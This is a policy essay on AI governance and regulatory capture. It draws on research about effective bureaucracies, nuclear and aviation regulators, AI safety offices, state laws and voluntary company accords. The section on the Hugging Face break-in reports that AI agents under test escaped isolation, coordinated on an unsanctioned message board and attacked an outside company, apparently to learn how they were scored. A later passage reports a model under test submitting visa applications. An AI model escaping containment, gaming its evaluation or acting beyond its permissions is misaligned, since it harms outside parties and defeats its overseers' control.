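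The Mythos and Fable order is the better example of what happens without an AI law. Officials thought they faced a dangerous model and had no procedure for dealing with one, so they used a law about foreign buyers and ended up cutting off Americans. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, Lutnick would have had to justify the order to Congress and eventually to the public. He might then have issued a narrower order or concluded that he didn't have a case.

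They wouldn't have changed which advisers the president listened to. The bill leaves the final decision with the commerce secretary, so the same rival advisers could still have lobbied Lutnick. He could also have kept using export controls. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the older export control law too, for instance by requiring a public explanation whenever an export order also takes a product away from people in the United States.

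CAISI's history doesn't quite fit either side's argument. The government left itself and the public less informed about the models it was worried about, but nobody used the office to punish a company, which is the abuse that sceptics predict. This was easy to do because CAISI's duties depend on what the administration wants. A legal duty to publish would have made the silence in June unlawful, or at least embarrassing. It would not have kept Burns in the job, since no bill before Congress tries to stop a president from choosing the office's head, and the Supreme Court might not allow one that did.

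If the allegations about the Gulf are true, they are the sceptics' best evidence, because they involve the government granting permission rather than punishing a company. Government approval is valuable to chip buyers because they can't import the chips without it, and any licensing system for AI models would create more such approvals. A company that receives a favour won't sue over it, so the courts that helped Anthropic would never hear the case. Supporters of licensing would need other protections, such as public lists of applicants and the reasons for each approval, and ethics rules that cover everyone who can influence the decision, including the president.

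## Whether sound agencies survive inside bad governments

A few honest, competent agencies might be enough for a state to govern AI, even if the rest of the government is corrupt or inept, as long as the politicians above them let them work. Researchers have studied such agencies for decades, mostly in poorer countries, and have found plenty of them inside bad governments, but they know much less about how to create one on purpose.

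### Why a politician would want a competent agency

Geddes argues in *Politician's Dilemma* that a president may believe the country needs capable officials but also find government jobs useful for rewarding the people who helped win the election. Better administration helps everyone a little, while the party workers who would lose their jobs have a strong reason to oppose it.

Her main case is Brazil between 1930 and 1964. Getúlio Vargas, then ruling as a dictator, created a civil service department that answered directly to him and chose officials by examination. Even Vargas limited the merit system to an elite and kept handing out lesser posts to supporters. When he lost power in 1945, the department lost its protector and much of its authority. In the 1950s President Juscelino Kubitschek tried something more modest. He left the ordinary bureaucracy to the parties and gave his most important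 development projects to small separate agencies with their own staff and money, which didn't answer to Congress.

Geddes also explains when legislators themselves will give up patronage. If two parties each gain five points of the vote by handing out jobs, neither loses ground to the other when both stop, so even mild public demand for honest government may persuade them. But if one party gains eight points and the other gains two, the first would lose a six-point advantage and will probably refuse. Reform is therefore more likely when rival parties benefit about equally from patronage. By the same logic, two American parties that each expect to lose power fairly soon might agree to protect an AI agency from both of them.

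McDonnell (2020), in *Patchwork Leviathan*, studied how such agencies work from the inside during nearly two years of fieldwork in West Africa, much of it with officials in Ghana. One unit in Ghana's finance ministry worked until three in the morning to finish the national budget, while people in other offices went home mid-afternoon. McDonnell argues that good officials achieve little when a government scatters them among colleagues who don't care, but that a group of them in one office can set its own standards and teach those standards to newcomers.

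A sound agency inside a bad government needs control over whom it hires and some protection from politicians who want favours. That protection can come from a political ally or simply from politicians' inattention. Many of the founders McDonnell studied had taken a first degree at home and a second abroad, so they had seen a working bureaucracy and also knew how to get things done locally. Her other cases include Nigeria's food and drug agency, which halved the rate of counterfeit drugs despite arson and kidnappings aimed at it, and China's salt tax inspectorate, which raised its net revenue by 747% in ten years while warlords were taking over the country.

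Hickey and Pruce introduce a study of similar agencies in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. They quote McDonnell's finding that Ghana's best and worst agencies differ in corruption about as much as Belgium and Mozambique do. But they put more weight on rulers than she does, arguing that effective agencies appear when a ruler builds an alliance with technical experts and gives a politically skilled director room to work. This gets much harder when the elite splits into competing factions. That is discouraging for the United States, where senior officials spent the summer of 2026 competing over who would test AI models.

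Hickey and Pruce's cases are finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities. Every ruler needs money and so has some use for an honest tax collector. An AI safety agency spends money and delays products that politicians may want, and when it succeeds, the public doesn't see the harm it prevented. Nigeria's drug agency is a closer precedent because it also stopped people from selling products. But fake medicine was already killing Nigerians, so the public could see why the agency was needed.

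### How an agency earns its independence

Daniel Carpenter, who later helped to write the strict definition of capture, first studied the opposite case, agencies that politicians couldn't control. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) opens with Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud", but in 1905 Congress gave Pinchot the national forests anyway. Pinchot had persuaded the press that nobody else understood forestry as well, and had built a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers.

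Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to it even though they would prefer it to do something else. He thinks that to earn this deference, an agency has to offer something politicians can't easily get elsewhere and draw supporters from many different groups, so that it doesn't depend on any single party or interest. The Interior Department had a reputation for neither. It controlled vast public lands and paid pensions in every state, but Carpenter calls it perhaps the feeblest agency of its time. His evidence suggests that a bill giving CAISI a legal basis and more money would help less than the bill's supporters hope, unless CAISI also finds defenders.

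CAISI has respected staff, and OpenAI and members of both parties have publicly supported it. But the National Security Agency can test what models do in cyberattacks, and private evaluators can do much of the rest, so a president who dislikes CAISI has alternatives, and no large group of voters would miss it.

An agency in a stronger position can resist factional misuse, as the US Post Office did. After 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt and his allies in Congress tried to turn its powerful investigators against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. An AI regulator would need to be able to resist in the same way. But these investigators worked under Anthony Comstock, and the independence that protected Roosevelt's opponents also protected Comstock's campaign to use the post to suppress whatever he thought obscene, including information about contraception.

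### What merit hiring is worth

Stories about individual agencies can't show how much good administration matters in general. In *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) tried to measure this across 35 developing countries. They asked 126 experts ten questions about each country's main economic agencies as they were between 1970 and 1990. The questions covered whether officials were hired by examination, whether they could expect a long career with promotions, and how their pay and prestige compared with those of private jobs. Evans and Rauch combined the answers into a scale on which the highest-scoring countries received about 14.

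Evans and Rauch asked for descriptions rather than ratings because an expert who knows a country grew quickly may assume its officials were good. Asking for descriptions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the experts answered in the mid-1990s and knew how each economy had done.

Countries whose bureaucracies were more merit-based grew much faster. After allowing for income and schooling in 1965, each extra point on the scale of how merit-based a bureaucracy was was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth in income per person over two decades. Poor countries in the sample were no less likely than richer ones to score well.

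Much of the result comes from Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which scored high on the scale and grew exceptionally fast. When Evans and Rauch controlled for membership of this group, the standardised effect fell by 60%, from 0.615 to 0.247, but remained statistically significant. The adjustment may remove some of the real benefit of good officials, but it may also remove the influence of something else the four had in common.

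Teorell, Cornell and Knutsen later used measures from many more countries, some going back to 1789, and found that earlier comparisons had "vastly overstated" the relationship. They are unsure whether there is any effect. If there is, it seems to work quickly and to be stronger in recent decades.

An AI agency probably still needs merit hiring, since people who don't understand a model can't test it. But the research on growth gives little idea of how much safer a better-staffed agency would make AI.

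### Corruption that leaves the agency standing

China grew quickly for decades despite widespread corruption. Ang, in *China's Gilded Age*, explains this by distinguishing four kinds of corruption. In a City Monitor interview, *China's Gilded Age shows how corruption infects bureaucracies and economies*, she compares the two kinds of theft to drinking bleach, small bribes for faster service to painkillers, and large payments for privileges to steroids. The last column of the table below applies her categories to an AI regulator, which she doesn't discuss.

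| Kind | What happens | Effect on growth | Likely effect on an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | Junior officials steal or extort small sums | Harmful | Inspectors invent violations and sell forgiveness |
| Grand theft | Senior officials embezzle large sums | Harmful | The testing budget disappears |
| Speed money | People pay small bribes to get past red tape | Harmful | Reviews finish before the tests do |
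| Access money | Businesses reward powerful officials for valuable privileges | Encourages investment, with serious risks | A well-equipped agency approves the wrong model |

Theft destroys state capacity, but access money, paid to officials for favourable decisions, can leave it intact because those officials need an agency that can carry the decisions out. Ang argues that Chinese corruption has shifted from theft towards access money since the country opened its markets, and that this is part of why growth survived.

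For AI safety, this ordering may be reversed. Access money encourages growth by helping favoured companies to build faster, and building too fast is what a safety regulator is supposed to prevent. China's experience is good evidence that a corrupt state can get ambitious things done, but much weaker evidence that it can hold back a profitable company with powerful friends. If the allegations about chip sales to the Emirates are true, they are an example of access money.

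### The agencies nobody writes books about

Geddes, McDonnell, Carpenter, and Hickey and Pruce describe different countries and periods, but similar conditions recur in their accounts. The successful agencies hired on merit and had a distinctive mission. They usually also had supporters outside the government, a patron inside it who needed results, or both.

Researchers tend to notice agencies that survived, which can make these conditions look more reliable than they are. Suppose a country has 100 agencies, of which 20 meet all the conditions. Five of those 20 survive, as does one of the other 80. A researcher who studied only the six survivors would find that five of them, or 83%, met the conditions, and might conclude that meeting them nearly guarantees survival. In fact, three-quarters of the agencies that met the conditions failed.

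McDonnell partly avoids this problem by pairing each success with a similar agency that did badly or was ordinary. For example, she compared Ghana's admired commercial courts with another of its high courts. A better check is to study agencies without selecting them for success. Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor did this for Brazil's 95 most important federal agencies, as they explain in Good Authority. They used records on 326,000 civil servants to measure each agency's capacity and its freedom from political parties, then counted ten years of news reports about corruption.

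More capable and more independent agencies had fewer reports of corruption. An increase in capacity from the level of a weak educational research foundation to that of the federal anti-corruption office was associated with half as many reports. By one count, more than half the members of each house of Brazil's Congress were then under investigation or had convictions, so good agencies can evidently exist under a very bad legislature. The study is less convincing about causes, because parties may be more eager to take over agencies that already offer opportunities for graft, and reporters may look harder at some agencies than others.

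*Two Faces of Autonomy*, from Stanford's CDDRL, summarises a later study in which Bersch and Francis Fukuyama warn against giving every agency more independence, or less, without considering what each can do. Independence from politicians helps a competent agency, but it may leave an incompetent one free to keep making mistakes.

### Nuclear regulators

Competent officials can also serve the wrong goal. The clearest example comes from Japan, whose trade and industry ministry was the subject of the study that inspired much of the research on effective bureaucracies. The ministry's successor, METI, promoted nuclear power and also contained the nuclear regulator, NISA. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the utility TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

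Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO before the accident amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission reported that both had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but didn't order it to act. The power companies had lobbied through their trade association to soften or delay new rules. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the danger was specific, the regulator knew about it, and the industry worked to avoid the cost of dealing with it.

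The commission also blamed Japanese culture, as World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) reported. That explanation is hard to act on and probably gives too little weight to how regulation was organised. Regulators outside Japan have had conflicting duties too. The American office that regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 also collected the government's oil royalties.

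A Japanese Advisory Committee for Prevention of Nuclear Accident urged the government to rebuild the regulator quickly, and it listed independence first among its recommendations. In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over. Parliament must approve its five commissioners, and the law restricts its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote stricter standards and made every reactor meet them before restarting. In 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault underneath.

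Politicians still choose the commissioners of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. In 2014 the commissioner who was strictest about earthquakes left at the end of his term, and the government appointed two new commissioners, one of them a nuclear engineer who had received research money from the industry. The authority's strictness has also slowed the restart of reactors. Japan had 54 before the Fukushima accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, although court cases and local opposition caused some of the delay. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdown made homes harder to heat and so killed more people than the accident itself did.

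The United States formally separated the promotion of nuclear power from its licensing in 1974. But the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited most of its staff, and apparently some of its attitudes, from its predecessor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator.

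A sound agency can also be weakened. In 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the nuclear regulator's commissioners and ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A deadline may well be reasonable for an agency that has often taken many years, but the dismissal showed the remaining commissioners that they could be removed too.

### A captured regulator in a safe industry

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do checks on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

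After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Congress then tightened the rules on delegated checks. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

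Yet flying has stayed very safe. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person, though these airlines carried hundreds of millions of passengers in a normal year. That period ended when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67. The record slightly overstates how well the FAA did, because both MAX disasters happened to foreign airlines flying a plane the FAA had approved. Even counting those crashes, few people would feel safer with no aviation regulator. This looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, where the industry's influence leads to deaths but the public is still better off with the agency.

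The FAA doesn't deserve all the credit for aviation safety. Separate government investigators study each serious accident and publish what they find, foreign regulators can ground a plane that the FAA still considers safe, and pilots' own lives depend on safe planes. Above all, engineers have learned from a century of crashes. A partly captured regulator can do well in an industry that survives its accidents and learns from them. AI has had useful warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no independent body has the job of investigating them. People who fear extinction also doubt that anyone would survive the worst AI accident to learn from it.

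### Four governments and their AI offices

Governments have given their AI offices very different combinations of money, knowledge and power:

| Body | Resources | Power over developers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | $10 million a year plus a temporary loan, and about 30 staff in August 2026 | None. Companies agree to tests | Little since the White House intervened in 2026 |
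| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million a year, and more than three times CAISI's staff | None. Companies agree to tests | Research, test results and testing software |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, within the European Commission's budget | Can demand information, test models and seek changes or fines | Mainly guidance and a code of practice |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Part of a large national agency that also controls online speech | Can keep a public chatbot off the market | Rules and lists of registered services |

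The British figure is inferred from comparisons with CAISI by ABC News and Transformer, which imply about the same budget after allowing for CAISI's loan.

UK AISI has used that money to produce results that companies acknowledge. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. The companies write these documents, so CAISI may have found problems that they left out or that the government classified. Still, CAISI's testers work in the same country as the developers, and some are very able, so a lack of talent does not easily explain the gap.

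The British office fits the research on effective agencies fairly well. It hires specialists and does work that few other offices can. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cybersecurity centre, so powerful people have a use for its findings. A Conservative government created it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. Its staff kept publishing after Labour changed "safety" to "security" in its name in February 2025, a few months before the Trump administration took "safety" out of CAISI's.

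UK AISI has no basis in statute. An unfriendly prime minister could shrink it as easily as the White House sidelined CAISI, and an American company could stop sharing its models with the institute. It also cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The research suggests that the institute survives because ministers find it useful, which gives it a reason to avoid findings that would be very inconvenient for them.

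The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, so there isn't much of a record to judge yet. The office is also meant to encourage European AI, and the history of nuclear power gives reason to worry about one agency doing both jobs. Its decisions on fines go through the Commission, which also has to consider trade with the United States.

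China has gone furthest in requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard called for developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and for the model to refuse at least 95% of those used in a test. The standard's list of dangers starts with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state.

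China's regulators show that officials can check many AI models before release without stopping the industry from growing, which some American opponents of licensing doubt. The regulators had registered more than 300 services by early 2025. But the checks mostly covered what chatbots say to the public, and a model that a company uses only internally can avoid them. Chinese officials have begun to include loss of control in their published lists of AI risks, so the same checks could expand to cover more of the dangers that worry Yudkowsky. For now, the regulators are mainly an example of an effective agency whose mission includes censorship, as Comstock's Post Office was on a much smaller scale.

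### When states act and Washington doesn't

AI companies in the United States have to deal with state officials as well as federal ones. California's frontier-AI law took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers publish and follow a safety plan, requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

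Both laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Neither requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and both came after bargaining with an industry that had already helped to defeat California's stronger bill in 2024. States can be captured too. California depends on technology companies for a good part of its income tax, which gives it a reason to regulate them lightly.

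California can also be tougher than Washington. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim yet. But California didn't need federal approval to sue, and the case lets a judge order OpenAI to produce documents about what went wrong, at a time when the federal testing office has mostly gone quiet.

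This could also multiply the opportunities for misuse. State attorneys general are usually elected and often want higher office, and suing an unpopular company is a good way to get attention. With fifty of them, at least one is likely to bring a bad case. But a bad lawsuit has to survive in front of a judge and usually leaves the company's product on sale in the meantime, unlike the export order against Anthropic. On balance, several governments with limited powers seem safer than one with a broad power and nobody to challenge it.

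Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to reduce the states' role. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome.

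A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges. Congress could override the states directly, and a national law could standardise reporting forms and deadlines while letting states sue over actual harm. How much power California keeps would depend on the wording. A clause that overrides state rules on AI safety plans might not affect a lawsuit like the one against OpenAI, but a clause that covers any state action over how companies develop AI could end it.

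## What is lost when governments stay out

If Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, AI safety in the United States would depend largely on companies' promises. The federal government tried something close to that in 2026, when it asked the leading developers for voluntary commitments. By December, the results gave some idea of which jobs companies and private groups can do without government.

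### What the companies promised

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, set the pattern by directing agencies to design a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, in addition to the classified cyber tests. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a new model was capable enough to be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and help choose those partners. Developers could also decline to take part, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

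The framework followed in August, but the administration kept it confidential. On 9 September, 28 groups, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could favour those companies and enable regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires showing that officials have drifted from a standard, which outsiders can't do if they haven't read it. Even people inside the companies told Gold in August that they weren't sure which models the government would review.

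On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company agrees to:

1. monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and make sure they don't hack into other systems;
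2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
3. bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check it as well;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Companies were already doing some of what the self-policing accord covers (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when Stan (2026) reported the first ones in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January. They will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

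Trump called the accord "morally binding". He predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they can't see inside each other's laboratories. Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission may still be able to enforce the accord, since it can pursue a company that deceives the public about its own conduct. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss its members.

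That leaves the auditors as the main check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore assess safeguards it had helped design, or agree to leave a model's most dangerous abilities out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but she is right about the gap. Another auditor warns, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that careless firms can undercut careful ones, as happened with credit-rating agencies before 2008. An auditor licensed under the FRONTIER Act would at least risk losing its licence and would have to send its findings to the government, whereas under the accord the findings go to the company's own board.

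The United States has also tried pledges before. Sixteen companies eventually signed White House commitments that began in 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies meant to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Congress has passed no such regulation, and some of the companies have now signed another set of promises.

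Outside researchers later scored the 16 signatories on what they had publicly done. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60% overall. But the average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The scores partly measure secrecy, since a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. They still suggest that companies more readily keep promises that are cheap or good for their reputation.

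### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of frontier models, investigated and reported in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

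OpenAI's response was better than a sceptic might have expected. It disclosed the attack, and outsiders investigated it. It announced that it would stop training models for several weeks while it made internal changes. In September it identified six more incidents and published a procedure for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for complicated cases. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic and Meta also reported their own incidents.

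No federal official ordered any of this, and a regulator would probably have taken longer to agree on the terms of a pause. So companies can act quickly and somewhat against their own interests, at least after a public embarrassment.

According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack, and that executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper checks. If the report is right, the company had the information it needed but didn't act on it. An outside authority that received the same warnings might have ignored them too, but it wouldn't have had a product launch as a reason to do so.

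OpenAI also decided how long its pause would last and what counted as fixing the problem. Its investigators needed the company's cooperation, whereas government air-crash investigators can demand documents and testimony. Hugging Face's users had no part in the process, and some people have turned to the courts. Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, and the state has since brought its own case. Both cases rely on judges and on statutes that legislatures passed, so the remedy for failed self-regulation still comes from government.

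Nothing obliges the next company to behave as OpenAI did. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that only exposes data may not count. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, says that what the companies are doing is good but depends on their goodwill.

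The federal government noticed this gap in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. A new White House task force told AI companies that delays in reporting such behaviour "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that reported late.

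Emil Michael, the official building the new reporting system, wrote the memo that justified calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company deciding whether to tell him about an embarrassing incident has to consider what else he might do with the information, and companies that fear retaliation will report less. A law could specify who may read the reports and forbid officials to use them in contract disputes, which an informal request can't do.

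### Who is independent enough to check

In September Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", and named METR as an example. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

METR has close ties to people in AI companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR started as a project inside an earlier non-profit of Christiano's. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

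METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. By its own account, some developers have given it free model access and computing credits, which matter less than a fee but still have some value. The timing of Christiano's appointment helps METR's case, but under a strict conflict-of-interest rule it would also matter when he and OpenAI began discussing the seat.

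METR has been accused of being too close to OpenAI and of being too close to Anthropic. Its published findings on the July attack embarrassed OpenAI, which counts against the first complaint but not the second, because an evaluator that favored Anthropic would also be expected to report harshly on Anthropic's main rival. Outsiders who can't examine the evidence have to rely on METR's reputation.

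The more general problem is that even an evaluator that refuses all payment needs companies to give it access. After a harsh report, a company can invite a friendlier evaluator next time or take longer to answer the next request, without complaining or threatening anyone. Evaluators also hope to work with these companies for years, and many have friends there or might want a job there. If that makes them cautious, it is much like the cultural capture that James Kwak describes in government agencies.

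Nobody has found an obviously better candidate than government to oversee AI. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, but it needs to keep those clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Competitors would look hard for faults but might exaggerate them, and few companies would show a rival their best work. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, would rely more on product liability. He argues in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) that an audit is a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, while liability grows with the harm a product does. (Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote most of the column and concluded that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture.) But liability works best when victims survive to sue and the company has enough money to pay them.

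A government office would hire from the same small group of experts. Christiano used to advise CAISI, and Collin Burns came to it from Anthropic. But federal employees generally can't work on a matter that affects a spouse's financial interests or involves a company they are negotiating a job with. Breaking that rule can be a crime. The rule might not cover Christiano's seat on a non-profit board, so it wouldn't remove every conflict. Still, a legislature decides what counts as a conflict for federal employees, while METR and its competitors decide for themselves.

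### Money, and tests that money can't buy

Public spending is the weakest part of the case for government in the United States. CAISI gets $10 million a year, far less than UK AISI. Philanthropists have spent more. In early 2025, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million on a single round of technical safety research, four times CAISI's regular annual budget. According to Erickson's column, which gives no source, Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion in total on AI safety advocacy. Even a tenth of that would be more than CAISI would receive in a decade.

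Company spending on safety is harder to add up, because the same engineers often make a model both safer and more useful. Companies' joint contributions to outside research have been small. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, set up a fund for independent safety research with a little over $10 million. The leading technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and $200 billion would be about 20,000 times the size of that fund.

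A company can also quietly drop a promise to spend on safety, whereas a legislature has to cut a budget in public. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing this work less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

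Philanthropic funding has a different weakness, which the quarrel over METR illustrates. When most independent researchers rely on a few donors who share a view of AI, and one of those donors was an early investor in Anthropic, opponents can dismiss the whole field as a faction. Public grants would give researchers another source of support. Britain has tried combining public and private support. In 2025 UK AISI, a public body, started a £15 million fund for alignment research, which it ran with support from partners that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and a private foundation.

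The United States might lose little funding by leaving safety research to donors, but some tests need a government however much anyone is willing to pay. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The tester would have to know that information already to recognise it in the model's answers.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk that private evaluators would struggle to test without government help. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment somebody writes it down, even if the writer has never worked for the government. A private evaluator who got a model to produce a workable design would have trouble confirming that it worked and couldn't legally publish it. Since 2024 the federal agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal has therefore tested Anthropic's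 models. The agency and Anthropic also built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones about 96% of the time in early trials.

These tests are still voluntary for companies. CAISI's agreements with the main developers let it evaluate models before and after release, Axios reported in May, and the nuclear work depended on Anthropic wanting to take part. A government that regulates nothing can still offer its secrets to companies that ask for help, but it can't test a company's model unless the company agrees.

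### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

OpenAI could pause for several weeks without losing much ground. According to Erickson's column, the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A three-week pause would use up roughly a sixth of that lead, and a six-month pause would use up more than all of it. OpenAI's closest competitors are nearer than that. For a pause longer than several weeks, the companies have to act together, as more than a thousand employees wrote in their open letter in July.

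Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to pause training together. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between rivals to produce less without asking whether it did any good. Violations can bring fines of up to $100 million for companies and up to ten years in prison for executives. A company may stop training on its own, and its rivals may decide to follow, but they face legal risk if they agree to stop. A joint pause in training is not quite the same as a cut in output, so nobody can be sure how a court would treat it.

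If AI companies agreed to slow down for safety's sake, their good intentions might not protect them under antitrust law. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, from a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a profession couldn't overrule Congress because it thought competition was dangerous.

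The courts have good reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced smog. Their agreement looked like cooperation on a technical problem, and it spared each company the cost of competing to solve it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An AI pact could go wrong in the same way if the companies slowed their work on safeguards or used a pause to raise prices.

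Amodei's essay proposed that the government "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Sacks replied that the companies were only pretending to need a suspension of antitrust law and really wanted a cartel. Such arrangements can indeed shut out competitors. For about 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American cities, and it never let in a new major carrier. An official pace for AI could protect today's leading companies in the same way. But the Board had full legal powers and chose to keep newcomers out. A time-limited pause that applied only above a set amount of computing power would leave smaller companies free to grow up to that limit.

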